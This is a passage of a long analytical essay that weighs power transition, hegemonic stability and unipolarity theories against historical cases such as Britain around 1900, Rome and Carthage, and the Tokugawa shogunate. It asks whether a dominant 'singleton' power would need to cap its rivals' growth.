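In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches or overtakes the dominant state in strength. This contradicted the older balance-of-power view, which held that equality keeps the peace and that a state with a large lead will use it to attack. Organski thought large leads were safe because weak states expect to lose and the strongest state already has most of what it wants.

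In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981) picture the international order as a pyramid. By the time newer powers grow strong, the state at the top and its supporters have already divided the benefits among themselves, and they rarely offer the newcomers more than a small part. The likely aggressor is therefore a strong but dissatisfied newcomer that attacks while it is still the weaker side. Its strength comes mainly from its population, its productivity and its government's ability to collect resources, and much less from alliances. If that is right, a leader has good reason to watch other countries' growth.

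Organski and Kugler tested the theory on pairs of leading states between the 1860s and the 1970s, using national output to measure power. They treated two states as equal once the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. The result that other scholars usually cite covers twenty cases:

| Relationship between the two states | Major war | No major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
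| Equal, neither overtaking | 0 | 6 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

If the five wars had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, all five would have been in the bottom row only about 1.6% of the time. But the cases aren't independent, since one world war can involve several pairs. Half of the overtakings happened without a major war, so something besides growth must have affected which ones turned violent. The row for a large lead over the next state, which looks most like a singleton's position, contains only four cases.

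Douglas Lemke's multiple hierarchy model treats each region as a small hierarchy with its own leader and challengers, so that wars between minor powers can also test power transition theory. His *Regions of War and Peace* (2002) found that dissatisfaction and near-equality of power made war more likely among smaller states too, though less clearly in some regions than in others. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy consider the model progressive, meaning roughly that it led to new predictions and did not merely protect the theory from facts that did not fit.

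Dissatisfaction has been much harder to measure than output. If researchers call a state dissatisfied because it went to war, power transition theory can't be proved wrong. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) collects reviews of a book by Steve Chan, a critic of the theory. In it, even J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory, concedes that its researchers haven't fully solved this problem. He and another defender, Tadeusz Kugler, reply that Chan overlooks much recent work, including better measures of how well governments can mobilise what their countries produce.

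### Disputes over who fights whom

*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) rejects most of power transition theory. It finds that power transitions are very rare, are usually peaceful, and more often result from wars than cause them. It also finds that differences in economic growth seldom produce transitions. This matters most for growth caps, because it suggests leaders have rarely lost their place simply by letting another country's economy grow faster.

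The record of power transitions, however, depends on how one measures power. Lebow and Valentino multiply a country's GDP by its population, which raises the scores of populous countries, while Beckley's measure lowers them. By Lebow and Valentino's measure, Russia was the strongest power in Europe from the early 1700s, the United States passed it in 1895, China passed the United States in the 1980s, and Britain never ranked first. Many of the governments involved would have been surprised by this ranking, and governments are unlikely to go to war over a transition they haven't noticed.

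In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses historians' judgements of which states were dominant, rising or declining to examine who started wars. He covers about 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. Rising and dominant powers fought each other in only two of them: the war France and England fought against Spain from 1648, and the Chinese attack on American forces in Korea in 1950. Dominant powers mostly attacked weak states, and none began a war against a rising power. Security accounted for 18% of the motives he coded, and standing, meaning a state's rank in the eyes of others, accounted for 58%.

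These counts are less decisive than they look because they depend on how Lebow classifies states. He treats Germany as an established great power from 1871 and Japan as one from 1905, and he recognises no dominant power between 1815 and 1917. Under this scheme, neither Britain's war with Germany in 1914 nor Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 can count as a clash between a rising and a dominant power. He also gives different totals for the wars that rising powers started, 29 in one passage of the paper and 16 in another.

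His figures for the largest wars depend less on these labels. Nine wars involved most of the great powers, and the side that started the war lost in eight of them. Usually it had expected a short war against a weak opponent, but other states joined in. A leading state that attacks a rival to stay ahead risks provoking a coalition that defeats it, as Louis XIV and Napoleon did when they tried to extend French dominance.

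### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known version of the argument today comes from Graham Allison, who calls the danger Thucydides's Trap after the Greek historian's remark that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's project at Harvard, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and the four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s.

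Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that the project never defines how fast a power must rise, or by what measure, to qualify. The project's website listed 14 more cases under consideration, only seven of which had ended in war. Adding them to the original 16 cases, 12 of which ended in war, would give 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, 12 or more wars in 16 cases would occur about 4% of the time, but 19 or more in 30 would occur about 10% of the time, so the choice of cases determines whether the result meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century, only one led to war, which may reflect nuclear weapons or other changes.

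Hanania's more serious complaint is that the list includes a rising state only if it threatens to displace the ruling one. This leaves out states, such as Japan after 1945, that became rich and never mounted a challenge. He compares this to picking out the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how many end up fighting, and concluding that any two strong men are likely to fight.

Allison grants that sixteen cases are too few to establish a law, and says he meant to explore a phenomenon. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* adds that the project tried to include every case since 1500, following leading historians' judgements, and that studying a whole population avoids selection bias. But this only addresses cases left out by accident. The project's definition excludes growth that led to no rivalry, and those cases are needed to learn how often growth alone endangers a leading power.

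Not all power transition theorists welcome Allison's support. In the roundtable, Kugler objects to equating the Thucydides Trap with the older theory, because criticism of Allison's loosely chosen cases may then discredit decades of more careful testing. Chan worries instead that leaders who hear often enough that transitions are dangerous may act on that belief and make it true.

### The costs of being the leader

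Hegemonic stability theory is about what a dominant state does for other countries. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser keeps its market open to goods that others can't sell elsewhere, lends abroad when private lenders stop, and supplies cash in a banking panic. Countries benefit from these public goods even if they pay nothing towards them, so most would prefer to let others pay. One very large country may gain enough to pay for them alone, and it then has good reason to want its customers and borrowers to prosper.

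Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a more selfish leader, which sets the rules largely for its own benefit and finds them ever more expensive to uphold. Its technology and military methods spread to others, so it must spend more to keep the same advantage, while its own people want to consume more and its economy grows more slowly. Eventually it can't afford its commitments. Gilpin thought a declining leader could respond in several ways:

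- It can raise more resources, by taxing its people more heavily, demanding tribute or using what it has more efficiently.
- It can attack the challenger before the challenger gets stronger, which Gilpin considered the most attractive response to leaders in this position.
- It can expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend.
- It can retrench, by abandoning some commitments, sharing others with allies or making concessions to the challenger.

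Suppressing the challenger is only one of a dominant power's options, and it has a poor record. France went to war in 1870 partly to stop Prussia's rise, and its defeat led to a united Germany with the strongest army on the Continent. Even victory may not hold a challenger back for long. Organski and Kugler found that countries defeated in major wars made up their losses in less than two decades and ended up about where they would have been without the war.

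A singleton has fewer of these options than an ordinary state, however. Sharing authority or conceding control would end its supremacy, and if it already governed the Earth, it could expand only into space. That leaves suppressing rivals or raising more resources, as in the earlier example of a singleton that taxes the world economy to stay ahead in arms.

Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), questioned whether order needs a single leader. Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth 30 to the world, divided in proportion to the size of each economy. A country with 40% of world output gains 12 and will pay for the good alone. If its share falls to 25%, it gains only 7.5 and won't. But it could split the cost with two countries that have 20% each, since the three together gain 19.5. Snidal argued that a small group like this can cooperate because each member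 can see whether the others are paying. He also noted that a dominant state may force others to contribute, or take most of the benefits, so its leadership doesn't necessarily benefit them.

His argument doesn't show that a small group could do everything people want from a singleton. Three states can share the cost of a lending fund even if a fourth refuses to join, but a ban on a weapon that could destroy civilisation fails if one capable state stays outside it.

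### Britain, the United States and Germany

Around 1900 Britain faced two fast-growing rivals, the United States and Germany, and was more hostile to Germany. If growth had determined British policy, the United States should have faced the greater hostility. According to the Belfer Center, American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and exceeded that of the whole British Empire by 1916. Germany also grew quickly, but from a smaller base. Its share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%.

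Britain gave way to the United States on almost everything they disputed. In 1895 the Americans intervened in a quarrel over Venezuela's border with a British colony, and the following January the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned that war with the United States in the not too distant future was more than a possibility. By the end of 1903 Britain had conceded American supremacy in the western hemisphere, including control of the future Panama Canal, and received nothing in return. The Admiralty also quietly stopped counting the American fleet under its Two-Power Standard, the rule that Britain should have as many battleships as the next two navies combined.

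In 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the British navy, accepted that the Americans could afford to build a larger one if they chose to, and concluded, "I would never quarrel with the United States if I could possibly avoid it." A year later he was convinced that Germany was building its new fleet for a war with Britain.

Geography explains much of the difference. The German fleet was based across the North Sea, and a Germany that defeated France could also control the coast opposite England. American battleships were an ocean away and threatened Canada and the Caribbean more than London. Britain could satisfy most American demands by giving up influence in places that weren't vital to its security, but letting Germany dominate the Continent would have endangered Britain itself.

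Britain also had a much better chance against Germany than against the United States. It could partner with France and Russia against Germany, but no state in the western hemisphere was strong enough to help it against the United States. In 1904 the head of the navy told Selborne that Britain could not escape "an overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, and that preparing for one was therefore a waste of time. Shared language and similar political institutions may have made concessions easier to accept, but they had not prevented the war scare of 1895.

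Britain accommodated the United States partly because it was too late to do anything else. Salisbury regretted that Britain hadn't intervened in the American Civil War, when it might have reduced the United States to "manageable proportions". That chance passed before most people could have known Britain needed it. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that dominant states fail to stop challengers partly because it is difficult to tell early which states will become challengers, and a rising state may deliberately accommodate the leader to avoid provoking it.

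The rise of the United States past Britain is probably the best historical support for the argument that a leader must limit its rivals' growth itself. To stay ahead permanently, Britain would have had to act in the 1860s, against a country with a small peacetime army and no plan to replace it as the leading power. But Britain would have been guessing that the United States would overtake it, and the same policy would have justified weakening several other large countries that never became a threat.

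Britain responded to Germany's naval buildup but did not try to limit its economic growth. It built more warships than Germany did and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, but kept its own market open to German goods. This worked in the narrow sense that Germany never overtook the Royal Navy, the one field Britain considered vital, and from 1912 shifted its attention back towards its army. German industry had nonetheless outgrown Britain's, and by 1914 it was making twice as much steel.

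The naval rivalry helped to divide Europe into hostile camps, but the war did not begin with it. German leaders feared Russia, whose army they expected to outnumber theirs by three to one in 1917. French money was funding railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks instead of the six that Germany's war plan assumed. Many German leaders wanted to fight while they could still win, which is the motive in Powell's model of preventive war. The Belfer Center mainly blames Germany's rivalries with Britain and Russia for turning a Balkan conflict into a general war. Lebow thinks German and Austrian leaders cared more about honour and standing and hoped to keep the war local.

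The two British policies were also connected. Concessions to the United States left Britain more ships to face Germany, and fear of Germany made the concessions more urgent. The two cases therefore can't show what Britain would have done about either rival alone.

Accommodating the United States served Britain well, since American loans, supplies and eventually troops were decisive in defeating Germany. But it didn't preserve British supremacy, and in 1922 Britain formally accepted that the American battle fleet could be as large as its own.

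### From a few rival states to a singleton

No state in these studies had a singleton's powers. Britain couldn't tax American steelworks, inspect German shipyards or forbid Russia to build railways. When a leader can do none of these things, a rival's wealth is a reasonable sign of the threat it may later pose. A singleton that could do all of them would have other ways to prevent an attack, so the historical record probably overstates the danger that a rival's growth would pose to it.

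Power transition theory implies that war is less likely early in a rival's rise than when the rival is near equality, which Organski and Kugler define as at least 80% of the dominant power's strength. In the earlier example of a 100-to-1 lead that shrinks by 3 percentage points a year, the rival reaches that threshold only about seven years before it draws level. But a singleton that waited until then to respond would already have nearly lost its supremacy, even without a war.

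The record gives less reason to expect that dominance can be permanent. Lebow and Valentino find that no state has been able to run the international system in its own interest, against the wishes of the other major powers, for any extended period. Even France, which Lebow counts as dominant for 156 years, never came close to ruling its neighbours unopposed. These leaders never had an overwhelming lead, so their failures can't show that a singleton with one would lose it. They also can't show that a lead could last without capping rivals' growth, because the sample contains no lasting lead. The nearest modern case of a state without an equal is the United States after 1991, which Nuno Monteiro has studied in his work on unipolarity, but it has held that position for only a few decades.

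## A dominant power that let others grow: the United States after 1991

For about 25 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no military equal and mostly let other countries get rich, including China, the one most likely to become its equal. Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argues that this restraint helped keep the United States on top. In his view, a dominant power that holds back its rivals' economies gives them a reason to arm, which endangers its own supremacy. If the same is true of a singleton, capping others' growth would encourage the rivalry it was meant to prevent.

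### A world with one great power

A unipolar world has exactly one great power. A great power needs a realistic hope of holding out against an all-out attack by the strongest state, and it must be able to sustain military operations outside its own region on a scale similar to that state's. Several countries meet the first condition, but Monteiro thinks only the United States meets the second. When he wrote, the US ocean-going navy was larger than the world's other seventeen combined.

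Monteiro calls states that pass only the first test major powers, and in practice these are the other countries with nuclear weapons. Minor powers pass neither test. This makes North Korea a major power and Japan a minor one, which he admits is awkward, but his theory is about who can deter an attack.

Monteiro also separates military power from latent power, meaning the wealth, population and technology that a state could turn into military power. He thinks scholars who expect American dominance to end soon and those who expect it to last both assume that a state whose latent power grows will sooner or later build forces to match. They disagree only about whether China's economy will catch up. Monteiro asks instead why a government would choose to spend its new wealth on weapons. This challenges the third premise of the argument for growth caps, that rivals can turn wealth into strength,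 because rivals that can do so may not want to.

### Why containment could backfire

In his outline of the book, Monteiro (2013) reduces the dominant power's economic choices to two: it can accommodate other major powers' growth or try to contain it. Militarily, it can withdraw from a region, defend the status quo there or try to revise the status quo in its own favour. He expects rising nuclear powers to respond as follows:

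| Economic policy | Military policy | Response of rising nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodate | Defend the status quo | Stop at a secure deterrent |
| Accommodate | Revise the status quo | Arm against the dominant power |
| Accommodate | Withdraw | Arm against one another |
| Contain | Any | Arm further |

The reasoning starts from the assumption that states care most about survival and need wealth to survive in the long term. Without nuclear weapons, a rising state can be safe only if it or its allies match the leader's forces, so no state stays dominant for long. But a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack can deter even a far stronger enemy. More tanks and ships would add little to its safety, while a contest for dominance could escalate to nuclear war. It therefore has little reason to arm further as long as its economy can keep growing.

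If the leader restricts the rising state's trade, investment or supplies of raw materials, the rising state may eventually become too poor to protect itself, even though nobody is about to invade it. That prospect gives it a reason to build more forces, which would make the restrictions riskier and more expensive for the leader to maintain.

Monteiro therefore recommends "defensive accommodation", which means defending the military status quo and letting other major powers grow. He accepts that one of them may overtake the American economy, but he expects military supremacy to last in a world with several large economies, provided the strongest state restrains itself.

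### The price in small wars

Accommodation doesn't bring peace with every state. A minor power at odds with the United States has had no rival great power to protect it since 1991, so it has a strong incentive to seek nuclear weapons. The United States wants to prevent that, and it can attack without risking war with another great power. Neither side can credibly promise restraint. This is the commitment problem in Powell's model, and Monteiro expects it to cause frequent wars.

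Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, an earlier article, counts the years that great powers spent fighting other states:

| Period | Great powers | Share of their years at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% |

The Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, but even if the United States had fought in all fourteen war years counted for that period, it would have been at war only 32% of the time. Still, the 59% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it represents only thirteen years, and eleven of those come from the overlapping wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001. A different reaction to those attacks would have produced a very different figure. Monteiro himself says the period is too short for a systematic test.

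### Beckley's and Layne's objections

The book's critics debated it with Monteiro in a published exchange in 2015 (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*). Michael Beckley, whose measure of national power appeared earlier, rejects the idea that states want only to survive and thinks their ambitions grow with their wealth. China wants to change several features of the status quo, including Taiwan's separate government and the American alliances along its coast, and a defensive American policy is unlikely to make it drop these aims. A nuclear deterrent might even encourage China to fight if its leaders believe that the other side's fear of escalation makes a short conventional war safe.

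Monteiro points out that China's military spending stayed at about 2% of its GDP for decades. Beckley replies that a constant share of a fast-growing economy still buys a large military. China's defence budget rose 170% in the decade before the roundtable, or about 10% a year. He compares China with the United States in the late nineteenth century, which pushed other great powers out of the western hemisphere while spending only 1% of its GDP on defence.

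Monteiro says his theory never ruled out a regional build-up. China was becoming able to impose costs on American forces near its own coast, which is different from being able to fight a long campaign in the Middle East or Europe. He also objects that if scholars assume states become more ambitious as they become stronger, rivalry follows from the assumption without further explanation. This complaint about method is fair, but it doesn't show that Beckley's assumption is false. Monteiro concedes that a state bent on changing the status quo might arm even if the dominant power accommodated it. The dominant power would therefore have to know which kind of state it faced before choosing a policy.

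Christopher Layne, the book's other main critic, argues that states also fight for status. Germany built its fleet before 1914 partly because a great power was supposed to have one. The American and Soviet governments kept competing in conventional arms even after each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Monteiro dismisses the German case because it predates nuclear weapons. The Soviet case is harder for him to dismiss, but it doesn't test accommodation, since the United States was openly trying to contain the Soviet Union.

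Layne also finds a contradiction in the theory. If fear of nuclear war stops a rising state from challenging a leader that accommodates it, the same fear should stop it from challenging one that contains it. Monteiro removes the contradiction by answering that the danger of war may be the same, but the state loses more by not challenging a leader that threatens its future. Layne argues that a contained state should still wait, because economic pressure works slowly and may collapse before it does much harm. Monteiro thinks the state's position would only decline while it waited. If Layne is right about waiting, a leader could contain a rival for years before provoking it to arm.

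National pride raises a further doubt. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, asks what Chinese policymakers would tell nationalists who complain that American destroyers cruise a few miles off China's coast. Monteiro acknowledges the danger but expects even a nationalist leader to find a global military contest too expensive.

### China's build-up as a test

More than a decade later, the American lead is smaller but still large. SIPRI (2026), a research institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that Chinese spending rose 7.4% to $336 billion in 2025, while American spending fell 7.5% to $954 billion. SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026) puts the United States at 33% of the world total and China at 12%. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* had put the American share at close to half. If Chinese spending kept growing by 7.4% a year and American spending stayed level, the two would be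 equal in about fifteen years.

China's nuclear arsenal has grown too. The Federation of American Scientists once estimated it at some 200 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 600, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) at about 620. Kristensen and Korda believe it is the fastest-growing of the nine nuclear-armed states' arsenals.

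It is uncertain how much further China's arsenal will grow. The US Defense Department estimates that China is on track for 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. To reach that number from 620 in mid-2026, China would have to add at least 85 a year, but the independent estimate rose by only 20 in the previous sixteen months. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that projections depend on how many missile silos China builds and how many it fills. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads by 2035 but hasn't repeated that figure since 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even 1,500 would be less than a third of the American or Russian total that Breaking Defense (2025) reports.

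Monteiro expects containment to come first and a wider build-up to follow. The United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, cut the telecoms company Huawei off from much American technology in 2019, and restricted sales of advanced AI chips in 2022. China's conventional build-up started well before these measures. Its defence budget rose by 170% in the decade to 2015, and it commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 2012. This order of events supports Beckley, at least on regional forces.

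The nuclear expansion fits Monteiro's sequence better. In 2021, independent researchers revealed three new fields with room for up to 320 missile launchers. That was after the tariffs and the measures against Huawei, but before the chip controls. But the Chinese government may have planned the fields before 2018, and it could have had other reasons to build them.

China's military spending of $336 billion is still a little under 2% of its roughly $19 trillion economy, about the same share as in 2015. That share should have risen if American restrictions had pushed China into a wider build-up. Military spending seems to have grown with the country's wealth both before and after the restrictions, as Beckley would expect. Monteiro could reply that the restrictions were too mild to threaten China's survival, since its economy kept growing.

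These data can't settle the dispute, partly because American policy was never purely accommodating. Layne pointed out in 2015 that the United States was helping China grow while trying to remain the strongest military power in East Asia. Monteiro calls that defending the status quo, but if Chinese leaders saw it as an attempt to extend American dominance, his theory would predict that they would arm.

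The new warheads are also ambiguous evidence. Under the theory, a state can keep arming until its deterrent is secure, and a force of 200 might not have been enough. *Unrest Assured* cites research suggesting that the United States had a chance of destroying even Russia's much larger arsenal in a first strike. China may simply have been making sure that enough of its weapons would survive one.

Future evidence may not help much in choosing between Beckley's and Monteiro's theories either. A Chinese bid for global military reach during the years of accommodation would have been the clearest evidence against Monteiro, but China made no such bid on the scale his definition requires. Now that the United States restricts Chinese technology, both theories predict more arming. If China builds forces that can fight long campaigns on other continents, Beckley can attribute them to its wealth and Monteiro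 to the restrictions.

### The deterrent a singleton would not allow

Monteiro's theory describes a leading state that can live with rivals it could never conquer. A singleton, by definition, could not live with such rivals, because a region with a nuclear force sure to survive attack could refuse to obey it. If the strongest state could control the external behaviour of all the others, Monteiro writes in *Unrest Assured*, "My theory would no longer apply."

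Without the deterrent, the argument for accommodation loses its first step. A region under a singleton would have no weapon that guaranteed its survival, so it might still want one even if its economy grew freely. Monteiro expects minor powers in the same position to seek weapons in secret and to risk attack when the leader finds out. Getting rich wouldn't remove the region's motive, and would make the weapons easier to afford.

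The warning against containment is also much weaker for a singleton. In Monteiro's theory, containment backfires because the rival can respond by building an army. A singleton that could detect and stop this could hold down a region's economy without starting an arms race. The region's people would have good reason to resent it, but their resentment would threaten the singleton less than a rival great power would.

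Germany and Japan may be a better precedent for a minimal singleton than China. Both became rich under American protection, and neither built nuclear weapons, although both could afford them. This looks much like a narrow threshold combined with free growth. Layne's explanation is that the United States must protect such countries well enough that they feel no need for their own nuclear weapons. Monteiro adds that a state is more likely to defy the leader when the leader protects that state's local rival. A singleton that protected every region equally might therefore face less defiance.

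However, Germany and Japan accepted American dominance partly because they feared other powers, especially the Soviet Union. A singleton's subjects would have no outside enemy to fear. They might still want protection from one another, but the power most able to harm them would be the singleton.

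## Four historical attempts to keep a rival weak

Other leading powers have gone further than the United States did after 1991 and limited their rivals by treaty or law. Rome did this to Carthage, Japan's shoguns to the regional lords, the naval powers of 1922 to one another, and the Allies to Germany after 1945. These cases support the argument for growth caps if limits on weapons failed until the leader extended them to factories and incomes. If limits on weapons held even as the rival got rich, a singleton might need only a capability threshold.

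### Carthage after 201 BC

In 201 BC Rome won its second war with Carthage, the trading city in modern Tunisia whose general Hannibal had spent fifteen years campaigning in Italy. According to Appian, in *The Punic Wars*, Carthage had to surrender its elephants and all but ten of its warships, and stop recruiting Celtic and Ligurian mercenaries. It also could not fight outside its borders without Rome's consent. It had to pay an indemnity for fifty years, at 250 talents of silver a year according to Appian, or 200 according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*.

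These terms left Carthage free to farm and trade. The indemnity was a fixed sum, so it took a smaller share of the city's income as the city grew. Livy reports that in 191 BC Carthage offered to pay off the remaining forty years at once, and that Rome refused. The yearly payments and the hostages Carthage had to provide gave Rome some control over the city's politics, which the Romans may have valued more than the silver.

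Rome relied on Massinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia, rather than a garrison to keep Carthage weak. Massinissa used vague wording in the treaty to take Carthaginian land. Carthage could not fight back without Rome's permission, and when it appealed to Rome, the arbitrators usually sided with the king. The Greek historian Polybius, who lived at the time, wrote that they did so because they thought it served Rome's interests, whatever the merits of the case.

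Carthage grew rich despite Rome's efforts to keep it weak. In *Carthago Delenda Est*, Vogel-Weidemann (1989) uses excavations from the preceding decades to argue that the city reached its peak between 200 and 146 BC. Its port seems to have reached its full size only in those years, and its multi-storey buildings compared well with those of the leading Greek and Roman cities. From the remains of shipsheds, Vogel-Weidemann infers that Carthage may have been preparing for war by 150 BC, and that the enemy must have been Rome, since a navy would have been little use against the Numidian king Massinissa. But the sheds were only storage for warships, so they are better evidence of latent power than of an actual fleet.

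The indemnity ended around 151 BC. That winter Carthage went to war with Massinissa without Rome's permission, which gave Rome a legal reason to attack. TheCollector's *The Third Punic War* recounts that Carthage accepted one demand after another, until Rome's terms included abandoning the city. The historian Adrian Goldsworthy, quoted in The Death of Carthage's *Why Did the Romans Destroy Carthage?*, has no doubt that the Romans provoked the war deliberately. The Carthaginians had already given up their weapons, but according to ancient accounts, their workshops made 100 shields and 300 swords a day. They held out for three years before Rome captured and destroyed the city in 146 BC.

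Historians disagree about how far the city's recovery explains this:

- **Fear.** Polybius and Appian name fear of Carthage as Rome's motive, and many modern textbooks agree.
- **Commerce.** Mommsen thought Rome destroyed Carthage for economic reasons. Later historians replied that the ancient sources mention no such motive and that the Romans made no attempt to use the port afterwards.
- **Numidia.** Ulrich Kahrstedt suggested that Rome wanted to stop Massinissa from absorbing Carthage and becoming too strong. But Massinissa stayed loyal to Rome until he died, and even asked a Roman general to divide his kingdom among his heirs.
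- **Appetite for power.** William Harris thinks the Roman senate made a cold decision to fight and then waited for a pretext.

Vogel-Weidemann combines the first explanation with something close to the last. She thinks the Romans had good reason to fear a resurgent Carthage, but also that from 168 BC they had begun to destroy potential enemies as well as actual ones. The fear fits a famous story in which the statesman Cato showed the senate fresh figs that he claimed had been picked in Carthage three days earlier. Vogel-Weidemann thinks he was showing how near the enemy was, not how good its farms were.

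Carthage's recovered wealth probably explains why it frightened Rome, but it explains less well why Rome attacked when it did. The city had been growing for decades, and Rome acted only after the indemnity had run out and Carthage had broken the ban on making war. Rome also destroyed Corinth in the same year as Carthage and had already abolished the kingdom of Macedonia, so it treated old opponents harshly whether or not they had become rich again.

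The siege of Carthage is better evidence for growth caps than Rome's decision to attack is. Though disarmed, the rich city rearmed quickly and held off the strongest state in the Mediterranean for three years. A singleton that relied on disarmament alone would have to monitor workshops as well as arsenals. But Carthage was defending its own walls, and nothing suggests that it could have replaced Rome.

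### The Tokugawa shoguns and their lords

Tokugawa Ieyasu ended more than a century of civil war in Japan by winning the battle of Sekigahara in 1600. He became shogun, or military ruler, but left about 260 regional lords, the daimyo, in charge of their own domains. According to Willamette University's *More About the Political Controls in the Bakuhan System*, redistributed land gave the Tokugawa nearly 7 million koku. Officials measured income in koku, each about 150 kilograms of rice. The domain of Satsuma was officially rated at about 770,000 koku and Chōshū at about 370,000, so the shogun had roughly 9 times as much as Satsuma and 19 times as much as Chōshū.

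Coalitions of lords were the greater danger to the shogunate. *Sankin Kotai* (Amyx, 1997) reports that the lords, even after their defeat, together far outweighed the shogunate and its retainers. The early shoguns therefore restricted what the lords could build and where they could live.

Some restrictions directly limited military strength. The shoguns restricted the construction and repair of castles, as Macmillan's *Tokugawa Government* describes, and banned the lords from owning large ships. They enforced the rules by confiscating land. In 1619 the lord of Hiroshima lost his domain after repairing his castle without proper permission.

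The best-known restriction was *sankin kōtai*, or alternate attendance. Each lord had to keep his wife and heir permanently in Edo, now Tokyo, and spend every other year there himself. The shogunate made this a formal duty in 1635. Guards at road checkpoints looked for guns being brought into Edo and hostages trying to leave.

Keeping two households and marching hundreds or thousands of retainers between them was very expensive. Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, gives the 1688 budget of the domain of Tosa:

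| Item | Amount (kan of silver) | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Edo mansion | 1,422 | 36% |
| Journey | 300 | 8% |
| Repaying merchants' loans | 1,042 | 26% |
| Everything else | 1,189 | 30% |
| Total | 3,953 | 100% |

Attendance therefore took about 44% of Tosa's budget directly, and probably more counting some of the debt. Domains usually spent 40 to 70%, according to the wiki.

The shoguns don't seem to have tried to maximise the drain on the lords' incomes, though it may have been a useful side effect of attendance. The shogunate repeatedly told the lords to spend less on attendance, according to *Exploring Japan's "Sankin Kōtai" System*, and in 1722 it cut their time in Edo from half to a quarter. Much of the spending was competitive display. Scholars long assumed that the shoguns wanted to drain the lords' incomes so that they couldn't afford to rebel. Clements (2022), in *Alternate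 Attendance Parades in the Japanese Domain of Satsuma*, traces this theory back at least to the Confucian scholar Ogyū Sorai, who died in 1728, and describes recent doubts about it.

Amyx thinks the hostages mattered more, and that the lords benefited from the arrangement too. Before 1600, a lord who gave his son to one neighbour as a hostage reassured only that neighbour. Once all the hostages were in Edo, any lord who broke the peace put his own family at risk. An attack on Edo would also endanger the families of every possible ally, so a rebel would struggle to recruit them. This limited the lords' ability to join forces, and it could work however rich each lord became.

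Japan had about two and a half centuries of internal peace under this system, and its economy grew. The lords had to sell rice in Osaka to pay for life in Edo, which broke down trade barriers between domains and created a market in credit. By the eighteenth century Edo had more than a million people and was larger than London. Many of the gains went to merchants. The shoguns and lords collected their taxes in rice, which became cheaper as harvests improved. Their expenses rose at the same time, so the shogunate did not stay rich even though its controls kept the lords in debt.

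In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate now needed the lords to defend the coast, so it lifted its ban on large ships, and in 1862 it cut attendance to 100 days every three years and let the hostages go home. Lords began meeting in Kyoto and plotting against the shogun. Chōshū rebelled, the shogun's campaign against it failed, and Satsuma became its secret ally. Both domains bought modern rifles through foreign merchants, and by early 1868 they had overthrown the shogunate.

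Foreigners undid the controls by forcing the shogunate to loosen them and by selling weapons to the rebels. A singleton with no rivals beyond its domain would face neither problem. The shoguns had tried to create the same conditions by closing the country to most foreign contact, which worked for about two centuries but left Japan militarily backward when the Americans came.

Clements also reports that from the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate could no longer make the lords attend at fixed times. Peace lasted another century, which suggests it didn't depend on strictly enforcing attendance, the most expensive rule.

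### The Washington Naval Treaty

The strongest powers at the Washington conference of 1921–22 accepted limits on themselves. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and a tonnage ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, as 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War, describes. The official text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), sets these ceilings:

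| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The three largest navies also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

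The treaty placed only slight limits on latent power. Governments could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. The treaty did not limit a country's steel production, trade or number of shipyards.

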